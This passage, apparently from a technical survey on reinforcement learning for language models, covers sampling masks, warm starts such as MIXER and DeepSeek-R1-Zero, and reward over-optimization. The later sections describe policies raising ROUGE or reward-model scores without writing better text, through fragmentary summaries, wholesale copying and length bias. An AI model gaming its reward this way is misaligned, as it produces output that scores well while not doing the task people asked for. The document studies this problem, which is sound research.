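A mask taken from the policy can also exclude more tokens as training proceeds. If training raises "horse" to 0.91 in the five-token example, it becomes the only allowed token. The gradient of the masked policy at that position is then zero, so "bike" can return only if updates from other contexts raise its probability. A mask from a separate, fixed model doesn't tighten this way, but its mistakes remain throughout training.

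### Keeping the mask in the gradient

The other common failure is to sample from the masked policy but compute the gradient from the unmasked one. Suppose every token in the five-token example has an advantage of 1. The average update should then be zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline is harmless. Instead, the average update to each token's score is its masked probability minus its original one:

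- horse: +0.048
- bike: +0.022
- wave: +0.010
- the: −0.050
- of: −0.030

Training makes "the" and "of" less likely even though the model never sampled them. If every advantage were −1, training would make them more likely instead. A baseline that exactly matched the masked policy's average reward would cancel this error on average, but baselines are rarely exact in practice.

Huang and Ontañón tested this mistake, which they call naive masking. It made the policy change far more between updates than correct masking did. On the largest map, training with naive masking took 49% of the available steps to reach the target score, compared with 18% with correct masking. But the final scores were close, at 38.5 and 40, and on the smallest map the naive version did better because it learned to fetch extra resources from the far side. NLPO's published pseudocode has the same mismatch, because it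 samples from the masked policy but computes PPO's probability ratio from the unmasked policies.

Martin and colleagues tried to train an unmasked policy on masked samples, correcting for the difference between the two distributions, so that they could remove the mask after training. This worked fairly well on CLEVR, where the score was 0.50 compared with 0.56 for the ordinary version. On VQAv2 the score dropped from 0.35 to 0.07, and the trained policy gave only 8% of its probability to words the mask would have allowed. This is probably because the correction multiplies each update by the share of probability the unmasked policy gives to the allowed words. The mask allowed at most 200 of the 14,810 words, so for a policy with random weights this share starts near 1% or lower, and the policy barely learns.

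Recent large-scale training instead applies the mask during both sampling and training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training with GRPO and using top-p sampling to keep extremely unlikely tokens from becoming training targets. But GRPO, like PPO, divides a token's probability under the current policy by its probability when sampled. If the sampling program records 0.598 for "horse" and the training program computes 0.55, the ratio starts at 0.92 instead of 1, before any update. Over 100 such tokens, the product of the ratios is about 0.0002.

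DeepSeek solves this by saving the mask, the set of allowed tokens, at every position during sampling and applying it to the current policy during training. A new mask computed from the current policy could exclude tokens that had already been sampled. If updates had raised "horse" to 0.63 and "bike" to 0.28, these two would already reach 0.9, and "wave" would drop out. Any sampled caption containing "wave" would then have a probability of zero. According to the report, top-p sampling with saved masks helped keep the model's language consistent during training, but the report doesn't give scores with and without them.

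*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a mask for another reason. Large training systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and rounding makes the two assign slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. If the raw scores differ by at most ε, the log-probability of a token with probability p differs by at most about 2ε(1 − p). The difference is therefore tiny for very likely tokens but can be larger for rare ones. Sampled rare tokens also tend to be ones whose probability the generating program overestimated.

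Li and colleagues mask only tokens less than about 1/440,000 as likely as the top token, a far looser rule than top-p at 0.9. Each program computes its own mask and renormalizes the remaining probabilities. If a sampled token falls outside the training program's mask, the ratio is zero and the text has no effect on the update. They report that this kept training stable on mathematics problems. But their bound doesn't fully explain why such a loose cutoff would be enough, because a token with a probability of 0.1 already has 90% of the maximum possible error.

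## Starting from a trained model

Most researchers train the policy by imitation before reinforcement learning begins, so that it already gives bad tokens little probability. An alternative is to start with an untrained policy and use a mask to prevent it from choosing bad tokens.

Without a trained model to start from, a policy would almost never earn a reward on the headline-writing task of Ranzato and colleagues. The vocabulary had 6,828 words, a headline had about ten, and the reward was ROUGE-2, the share of the human headline's two-word sequences that the model reproduced. An untrained network gives every word roughly the same probability. Two ten-word headlines have nine two-word sequences each, which makes 81 possible matches, so the chance that a random headline shares a sequence with the human one is about 81 in 6,828², or 1 in 576,000. The training set had about 179,000 headlines,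 so an untrained policy writing one headline per article would go through the whole set about three times, on average, before earning its first nonzero reward.

After imitation training, the model's greedy headlines scored 13 on ROUGE-2, so on average they contained more than one of the nine two-word sequences in a ten-word human headline. At a perplexity of 50, the chance of writing that headline word for word would still be only about 1 in 10¹⁷. But ROUGE gives partial credit, so nearly every batch contained some better and some worse headlines to learn from.

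### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues' method, MIXER, starts with imitation and then hands over to REINFORCE a few words at a time:

1. Train the model with cross-entropy alone, for 20 passes through the data on headlines and captions and 25 on translation.
2. For the next five passes, keep cross-entropy for all but the last two words of each text (three in translation). The model samples those last words itself, the program scores the complete text, and REINFORCE updates the model on the sampled words.
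3. Move the boundary two or three words earlier, train for five more passes, and repeat until REINFORCE covers the whole text.

In the first mixed round, the text before the boundary is human-written and the model chooses only the last two words, so any difference in score comes from those two choices. If about 50 words are plausible at each position, there are 2,500 possible endings, compared with 50¹⁵ complete texts of 15 words. By the time the model has to write the opening words too, it has already practiced finishing texts.

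The table shows test scores with greedy generation. The middle column gives scores for mixing the model's own words into the training input, the earlier remedy for exposure bias.

| Task | Imitation | Own words in the input | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captions (BLEU) | 27.80 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

The table has no column for plain REINFORCE because training with it never converged. Ranzato and colleagues also tried combining the two losses without the gradual schedule, but training still failed.

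Reinforcement learning clearly helped with headlines. In translation, however, 2.4 of the 3.0 points gained came from mixing the model's own words into the input, without any reward. The experiments also don't separate the effect of MIXER's trained start from that of its schedule. The later three-stage recipe kept the trained start but dropped the schedule and applied PPO to whole answers from the first update, so the schedule can't be essential once the starting model is good enough.

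### When all the samples score about the same

A trained start also fixes a problem that remains even if we can compute the policy gradient exactly. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the rewards of the model's samples hardly vary. Let V(x) be the expected reward for prompt x and σ(x) the standard deviation of the reward, with all rewards between −1 and 1. Then

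‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 L γ σ(x)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output in tokens and γ measures how strongly the model's parameters can affect its token scores. The bound doesn't depend on whether V(x) is high or low. If every answer the model writes earns 0.2 and the best possible answer earns 1, the gradient is still zero.

The reason becomes clear when we use V(x) as the baseline:

∇V(x) = E[ (R(x, y) − V(x)) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

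The policy computes its probabilities with a softmax, so each token contributes at most 2γ to the size of ∇ log π, and a whole text at most 2Lγ. The gradient is therefore at most 2Lγ times the average distance of the reward from its mean. That average is at most σ(x), which gives a bound of 2Lγσ(x), slightly tighter than the one Razin and colleagues prove. Their proof separates the outputs into those with rewards near the mean, whose contributions to the gradient nearly cancel, and outliers, which must be rare if σ(x) is small.

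Drawing more samples doesn't solve this problem, because the gradient itself is tiny, however accurately it is estimated. Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't solve it either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and prompts with varied rewards still dominate that gradient. Razin and colleagues show that PPO has the same problem at the start of each round of updates, when the current policy is identical to the one that generated the batch. GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly compensates, but it doesn't help when every answer in a group gets the same reward.

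Imitation gives a large gradient even when the model rarely chooses the right answer. Suppose a model must choose between a right and a wrong answer, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the right one. Let p be the probability of the right answer. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the exact reinforcement learning gradient is p(1 − p), which is near 0 when p is small. The imitation gradient is 1 − p, which is then near 1. The table shows roughly how many steps each method needs to reach p = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1.

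| Starting probability | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,100 | 80 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 150 |

Razin and colleagues proved the general version for a linear classifier. Training time grows at least as fast as 1/σ² with reinforcement learning, but only with the logarithm of 1/σ with imitation. The gap may be smaller in practice because real networks share parameters between prompts, so progress on one prompt can speed up progress on another.

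### Testing the theorem

To find out how common such prompts are, Razin and colleagues sampled ten outputs per prompt on the seven text generation tasks that Ramamurthy and colleagues had assembled, using the same small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Many prompts had almost no variation in reward, even though the average reward was low, on three of the tasks: NarrativeQA (answering questions about a passage), ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and CommonGen (writing a sentence with given words).

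The pretrained model often ignored the task and continued the input text instead, and these continuations all got about the same low score. On the film review task, the model was supposed to continue the text, and for most prompts the rewards either varied or were high on average.

PPO changed the reward less on prompts whose rewards varied little at the start. The correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the size of the change in its reward was 0.48 on NarrativeQA, compared with 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. On film reviews it was 0.72 for both methods. Across the seven tasks, PPO did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning where these low-variation prompts were more common.

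These correlations could also reflect poor exploration, since a model that never samples a good answer can't learn from one. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient from the reward of every label, without sampling. During pretraining, each example had several randomly chosen labels besides its true one. During fine-tuning, only one label earned a reward for each example, and for some examples it was a label the model had not learned to give. On those examples, reinforcement learning failed to reach high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum. The result was the same for three kinds of network, two trained on images and one on text. Reinforcement learning also stalled when the starting reward was fairly high but uniform.

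They then tried the usual remedies on NarrativeQA. The table shows the best test reward from three settings of each remedy, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Test reward |
|---|---|
| PPO with default settings | 0.116 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.048 |
| Higher temperature | 0.118 |
| Bonus for high entropy | 0.113 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 0.544 |

Raising the temperature or entropy makes the outputs more varied, but the space of possible texts is so large that most of the new outputs are just as bad.

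If supervised fine-tuning helps mainly by creating variation in the rewards, a little of it should be enough. On NarrativeQA, fine-tuning on 1% of the labeled inputs for 40% of the usual steps let PPO reach 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised fine-tuning. PPO improved the reward 5 to 18 times more after supervised fine-tuning than without it, depending on how many examples and steps the fine-tuning used.

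This is good evidence that the first few examples account for most of the benefit, but weaker evidence about why. The examples also teach the model what a good answer looks like, and the NarrativeQA experiment doesn't separate that from the effect on variation. The classification experiments make the theorem's explanation more convincing, but they used small networks. None of the experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences.

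### General pretraining and task examples

"Starting from a trained model" can mean starting after general pretraining, which teaches a model to predict ordinary text, or after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to do a particular task. In MIXER, one imitation phase served both purposes, because the network began with random weights and learned English from the headlines and captions. Razin and colleagues' models already wrote fluent English, but they still needed examples to learn to answer the question instead of continuing the passage.

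For tasks like these, a few examples mostly show the model which of its existing abilities to use. If so, the exact amount of fine-tuning shouldn't matter much once the model attempts the task. OpenAI's tests for InstructGPT, the instruction-following models it trained with the three-stage recipe in 2022, fit this prediction. OpenAI started PPO from models that had gone through the human demonstrations once or twice, with pretraining text making up 0%, 10% or 50% of the mixture. People gave the resulting models similar ratings, and only the 10% mixture stood out. OpenAI chose two passes with that mixture, whereas the models it trained only by supervised fine-tuning went through the demonstrations 16 times.

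The tests show only that the recipe wasn't fragile across these starting models. All of them had learned from at least one full pass over the demonstrations, so the tests can't show what would have happened without demonstrations.

### Reasoning models without task examples

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to a large pretrained base model. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to solve competition mathematics.

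Each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers each. A program rewarded answers for being correct and for putting the reasoning and the final answer in separate marked sections. During 10,400 steps of GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised it to 86.7%.

The starting accuracy helps explain why this worked. If the model solves a question 15.6% of the time, 16 samples contain both right and wrong answers in 93% of cases, so the rewards vary and the gradient doesn't vanish. The prompt also partly replaced the usual examples by describing a conversation in which an assistant reasons before answering.

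The base model had also seen worked solutions during pretraining. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer technical report on the same models, it had 671 billion parameters and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a large amount of mathematics and code. The developers acknowledge that this text contained a lot of written reasoning, and that some web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, though they hadn't added such answers deliberately. R1-Zero therefore shows that a separate phase of training on task examples is unnecessary for mathematics if pretraining has already supplied enough similar material, but not that reinforcement learning can work without any examples.

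R1-Zero also had clear weaknesses. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was poor at writing and general questions. To fix this, Guo and colleagues built DeepSeek-R1 in four stages:

1. Fine-tune the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Apply reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
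3. Fine-tune again, on a mixture of reasoning and general examples.
4. Apply reinforcement learning again, using reward models for general requests.

The table gives scores for R1-Zero and for DeepSeek-R1 at three points. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and Arena-Hard compares answers to general requests.

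| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

Training on the examples alone raised the IF-Eval score 25 points above R1-Zero's, and the reinforcement learning that followed barely raised it further. A checkable reward for mathematics doesn't measure how well a model follows other instructions, so it can't teach that skill. On two of the three reasoning tests, the final R1 still scored below R1-Zero. This fits the suspicion that human examples can hold a model back, but the two models' training also differed in other ways. For instance, the one-language reward used for R1 slightly lowered performance.

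### The same approach at a trillion parameters

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to two base models, one with 104 billion parameters and one with a trillion. The larger model scored 89% on AIME 2024 and 83% on AIME 2025 after 3,600 steps. The smaller one scored 72% and 64% after 5,200 steps.

Tang and colleagues point out that a base model rarely reasons step by step, because the tokens that begin such reasoning have very low probability. So they changed PPO's clipping to make rare tokens always contribute to the gradient, and kept a KL penalty in this first stage to prevent the run from collapsing. They also started with easier problems and a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer, which they gradually raised to 64,000. Like MIXER's schedule, this kept the task manageable while the policy was still weak.

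The larger model organized its reasoning into numbered steps and checked its own answers without any reward for doing so, while the 104-billion-parameter model did so only with a specially designed reward.

The main flaw this time was that answers kept getting longer, even on problems the model already solved reliably. In tests on the smaller model, doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but barely improved the reward. The loss that Tang and colleagues used in this stage gives longer answers more weight. They had chosen it because base models write short answers, but it kept lengthening answers that were already long enough.

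They solved this with supervised fine-tuning. For each question, they sampled several answers from the trained model, kept the shortest correct one, and had the model remove redundant parts. They then fine-tuned the original base model on the results and resumed reinforcement learning. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1% after fine-tuning and to 92.5% after the second round of reinforcement learning. The complete system therefore uses a warm start, with examples the model wrote itself.

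The smaller model also did better learning from examples. It scored 86% on AIME 2024 after imitating a trained model's answers, about 15 points higher than after learning by its own trial and error.

### Coverage of good answers

Starting models differ in how often they already write a good answer, which researchers call coverage. Let p be the probability that the starting model π₀ answers a given prompt correctly. If we keep only its correct answers, we get a new policy:

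π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) / p for correct answers, and 0 for all others

Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly with probability p, and let π* be the policy that gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the starting model. Each correct answer is 1/p times as likely under π*, so the KL divergence of π* from the starting model is log(1/p), the smallest possible for any policy that is always right. Finding a correct answer by sampling from the starting model takes 1/p attempts on average. At p = 0.001, the divergence is 6.9 nats and the search takes about 1,000 samples. If p is one in a billion, the divergence is only 20.7 nats, but the search takes about a billion samples. A good policy can therefore be fairly close to the starting model in KL divergence and still take far too many samples to find.

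Small improvements at each step of a solution have a large effect on p. If a solution requires ten correct decisions in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. If fine-tuning raises the success rate per decision to 80%, it succeeds about once in nine. For a solution with 30 decisions, the same improvement reduces the number of attempts needed from about a billion to about 800. MIXER reduced the number of attempts differently, by taking the earlier decisions from human text so that the model made only the last two or three.

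Perplexity is a poor guide to coverage because it averages over all tokens. Suppose two models give the same probabilities to every token in a 100-token solution except one crucial token, to which the first gives a probability of one half and the second one in a million. The second model's perplexity on this text is only 14% higher, but it needs 500,000 times as many samples to write the solution.

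These calculations treat each prompt separately, which makes reinforcement learning look more limited than it is. A network that learns to check its work on easy problems may also check it on harder ones, raising p on those problems before it has received any reward for them. Tang and colleagues found signs of this in pass@1024, which rose early in training and then leveled off while accuracy on single attempts kept improving. Yue and colleagues had seen no early rise in pass@256 in their GRPO run on a much smaller model.

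Tang and colleagues' measurements don't establish their conclusion that pretraining sets a rigid upper limit and that reinforcement learning can't supply a mathematical idea missing from the pretraining data. One training run could also level off because of its choice of problems or its limit on answer length, and even pass@1024 misses very rare solutions. The evidence better supports a limit on how much can be learned with a practical amount of compute. When the starting model almost never succeeds, using a few solutions from elsewhere, like the teacher's solutions that Cai and colleagues used, takes much less compute than sampling more.

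## How models gained reward without writing better text

A trained starting model produces samples with different scores, so reinforcement learning can make the higher-scoring ones more likely. This improves the text only if those samples are also better. Every score researchers tried was a proxy for quality, and any proxy overrates some texts.

### Why optimization finds the errors

Suppose a score is a text's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the model writes 100 texts and we keep the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.5 above average. The text's quality will be only about 1.8 above average, because half of its lead is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. If quality and error both average zero, a text with score s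 has an expected quality of

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Expected quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. It falls only if the score is least accurate for the highest-scoring texts.

A rare flaw in the reward is enough for a model to score higher without writing better text. Say one in 10,000 of the model's texts is nonsense that gets the top score. If we keep the best of ten samples, we pick nonsense about once in 1,000 tries. If we keep the best of 10,000, we pick it 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning doesn't need that many samples per prompt, because each time the policy writes such a text, the update makes similar texts more likely. A policy that writes only such texts can be only log(10,000), or 9.2 nats, from the starting model in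 KL divergence.

### Word overlap

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) gives a clear example. Paulus and colleagues first trained a model to imitate human-written summaries of news articles, then continued training with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the summary and the human reference, even if other words come between them. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

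| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Imitation, then both losses together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning gave the highest ROUGE scores and the least readable summaries. One summary, of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, ended in fragments like "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It also credited Button with beating a rival whom Hamilton had beaten. The human summary contains nearly the same words about Hamilton, so the false statement still counted as overlap. This summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation-trained model's summary of the same article scored 41.58.

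Changing the overlap measure didn't help. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly. Nor did the trained starting model prevent the problem. What worked was keeping the imitation loss during reinforcement learning:

L = γ L_RL + (1 − γ) L_imitation

The imitation loss penalizes fragments because people rarely write them, but it doesn't correct ROUGE's errors. The combined loss kept about half of the ROUGE-1 gain on this dataset and over 90% of the gain on *New York Times* articles.

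*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a milder case. The reward was a variant of BLEU for single sentences, and the loss again included an imitation term. On English–French, reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. People fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rating was 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after.

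Wu and colleagues suggest that the sample or the BLEU gain may have been too small for a difference to show, or that BLEU doesn't match what people value. An older translation system in the same test had a BLEU score of 37.0 and a human rating of 3.87. If ratings kept rising with BLEU at the same rate as between that system and the model before reinforcement learning, the extra 0.81 points should have added about 0.14 to the rating. A test with 500 sentences could miss an improvement of that size, so the test found no evidence of better translations but didn't rule them out.

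Changing how the program chose translations could also produce part of the BLEU gain without reinforcement learning. When the program chose translations by probability alone, reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the development set by 1.7 points. After Wu and colleagues added simple rules that adjust for length and penalize untranslated parts of the sentence, reinforcement learning added only 0.8 points. They left it out of their experiments on Google's production data.

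### Human judgment and the copying model

People's judgments of which text is better are less crude than word overlap, but they can also be a poor guide. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four summaries. They trained a reward model on about 60,000 of these choices, then used PPO to optimize a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They did this separately for Reddit posts and news articles.

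The models trained directly from the pretrained GPT-2 learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Models that first had supervised fine-tuning did so 6% and 30% of the time. Labelers still preferred the copying models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 of each model's summaries per dataset for claims that the source didn't support. They judged 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 11 and 20 for the models that started with supervised training. Those models paraphrased, but often swapped names or merged sentences into false statements. The copying models also chose what to copy. On Reddit, the summary began with the post's first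 three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with something like "hi" or "okay". Even so, labelers slightly preferred a program that always copied the first three sentences.

Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is also much faster than judging a paraphrase, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers relied on this shortcut. When picking the best of four samples, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labelers only 38% to 46%. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

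The labelers weren't entirely to blame, however. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers much more carefully, and they too preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human summary. They rated the first three sentences 6.23 out of 7 on average and the human summaries 5.54, though adjusting for length reduced the 6.23 to 5.68. The researchers examined 20 cases where the preference was especially strong. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, often because its writer expected readers to have seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article.

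On Reddit, by contrast, copied openings did poorly with the better-trained labelers. So the 96% preference for copies in 2019 looks more like a labeling problem, while the preference for copied openings on news is partly due to bad human summaries.

### What reward models get wrong

Even when labelers judge well, a reward model only approximates their judgments. To find out how far they could trust one, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against the same reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labelers preferred the summaries less often, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

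One of these over-optimized policies had a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting model, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the two main policies in the study. This policy's summaries were long and strange but still gave the rough gist of the post. Without a KL penalty, such training can end in gibberish.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward models on pairs where they knew which summary was better. The model with 6.7 billion parameters did well at some of these tests. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it gave the original a higher score 97% of the time. Other tests exposed odd errors:

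- The researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time. Roughly two thirds of the whole dataset came from forums about relationships, where such a question often fits, so the model had probably learned to treat it as a good sign. The larger reward model made this error about a quarter of the time.
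- When a summary consisted of the post's title written twice, the larger reward model scored it above the title written once in 42% of cases. The smaller one did so in only 15%.

More generally, reward models could be biased toward longer text. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries by editing them, then tested whether the larger reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit made the summary longer, the model preferred it 89% of the time, about as often as people did. When the edit made it shorter, the model preferred it only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 76% for people.

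The trained policies wrote longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that adjusting for length would lower the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate against human summaries by about 5 points, to 65%. Length also explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. Some of this gain was legitimate, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, which labelers valued. But a reward model that learns to favor length from short summaries can badly misjudge long ones. Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

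### The shape of over-optimization

Human labels are too expensive for measuring quality at every stage of many training runs, so Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as true quality. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's judgments of about 90,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized against the proxies and measured the gold score, setting the starting model's average to zero.

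They expressed the result in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They used two methods: reinforcement learning with PPO, and best-of-n sampling, which writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold scores followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero gives

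d* = e^(α/β − 1),  R(d*) = β d*

Quality returns to its starting level at e times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The peak distance grows exponentially with α/β, so small improvements in the proxy have large effects. If α/β is 3, reducing β by a tenth nearly doubles the KL divergence at the peak and raises the peak score by 26%.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be accurate close to the starting model, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

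Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy benefited less from optimization against the proxy but didn't exploit it more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion, though Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

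Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to texts unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as answers far longer than any in that data. The independent errors in the opening example can't explain the fall. The main weakness of their experiment is that the gold model had the same architecture as the proxies and may share some of their errors. Their curves also don't show how far the gold model's scores differ from what people want.

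### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, showed a similar rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the fits give no reason to prefer one over the other.

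Rafailov and colleagues also added a length correction to the training objective. Over-optimization continued and may have got worse, so length can't be the only feature that policies exploit.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the policy stays within K nats of the starting model, the reward model learns from M comparisons, and a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in quality is at most

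σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Even with perfect knowledge of quality, a policy that moves K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). The comparison data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant, and can at best identify the best of those. Once K exceeds ln(2pM), moving further can't raise the bound, and the policy risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

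To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The two logarithmic curves fit almost equally well, and both imply that returns to data diminish sharply. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only about 40%.

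The theory treats answers as unrelated, but training a real reward model on one answer also changes how it scores others. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, so the rule for data still needs to be tested on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Improving the reward

Besides limiting how far the policy moves, researchers can make the reward harder to exploit. One way is to collect labels on the policy's recent output, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of text it will score.

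Ziegler and colleagues collected labels on the policy's output continuously as it trained, and retrained the reward model 19 times during each run. On summaries, labelers preferred the resulting policy about 65% of the time to one whose reward model was trained on the same number of labels, all for the starting model's output. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story cheerfully, continuous collection made no difference. It also left little time for quality control. By the time the labeling company identified a careless labeler, that person's choices could already be in the training data. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, by collecting labels, training the reward model, optimizing the policy against it, and then collecting labels on the new policy's output.

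Gao and colleagues' formula gives an idea of what repeated batches might achieve. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round and the same α and β throughout. The total gain is

k × (d/k) (α − β log(d/k)) = d (α − β log d) + β d log k

A single round gains β d at the distance where its gain would peak, so using two rounds would increase the gain by 69%. The constants probably change in practice, and the formula must fail for large k because it predicts unlimited improvement.

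Stiennon and colleagues switched to batches and worked much more closely with their labelers. They trained the labelers on examples, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and dismissed the weakest labelers. On one set of paired summaries, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

The copying problem didn't return. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy took 46% of its text from the Reddit post, measured by overlapping word pairs, compared with 49% for the supervised model. But this policy started from a supervised model, which had already greatly reduced copying in 2019, so it isn't clear how much the better labels contributed.

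Larger reward models also helped. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy at predicting labelers' choices by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling its training data raised it by 1.1. The table shows how often different measures agreed with a labeler's choice between two summaries of a Reddit post, before and after reinforcement learning. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

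| Measure | Supervised model's summaries | Trained policy's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model, 6.7B | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Reward model, 1.3B | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

After training, even people found it harder to choose between the policy's summaries, probably because the summaries were closer in quality. The larger reward model's agreement with labelers fell no more than labelers' agreement with each other, so the policy had apparently not yet exploited that reward model much. ROUGE had become useless for choosing between the policy's summaries.

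These improvements took thousands of hours of labeling, so Stiennon and colleagues couldn't test whether putting the same effort into writing example summaries would have worked as well.

### Checkable rewards

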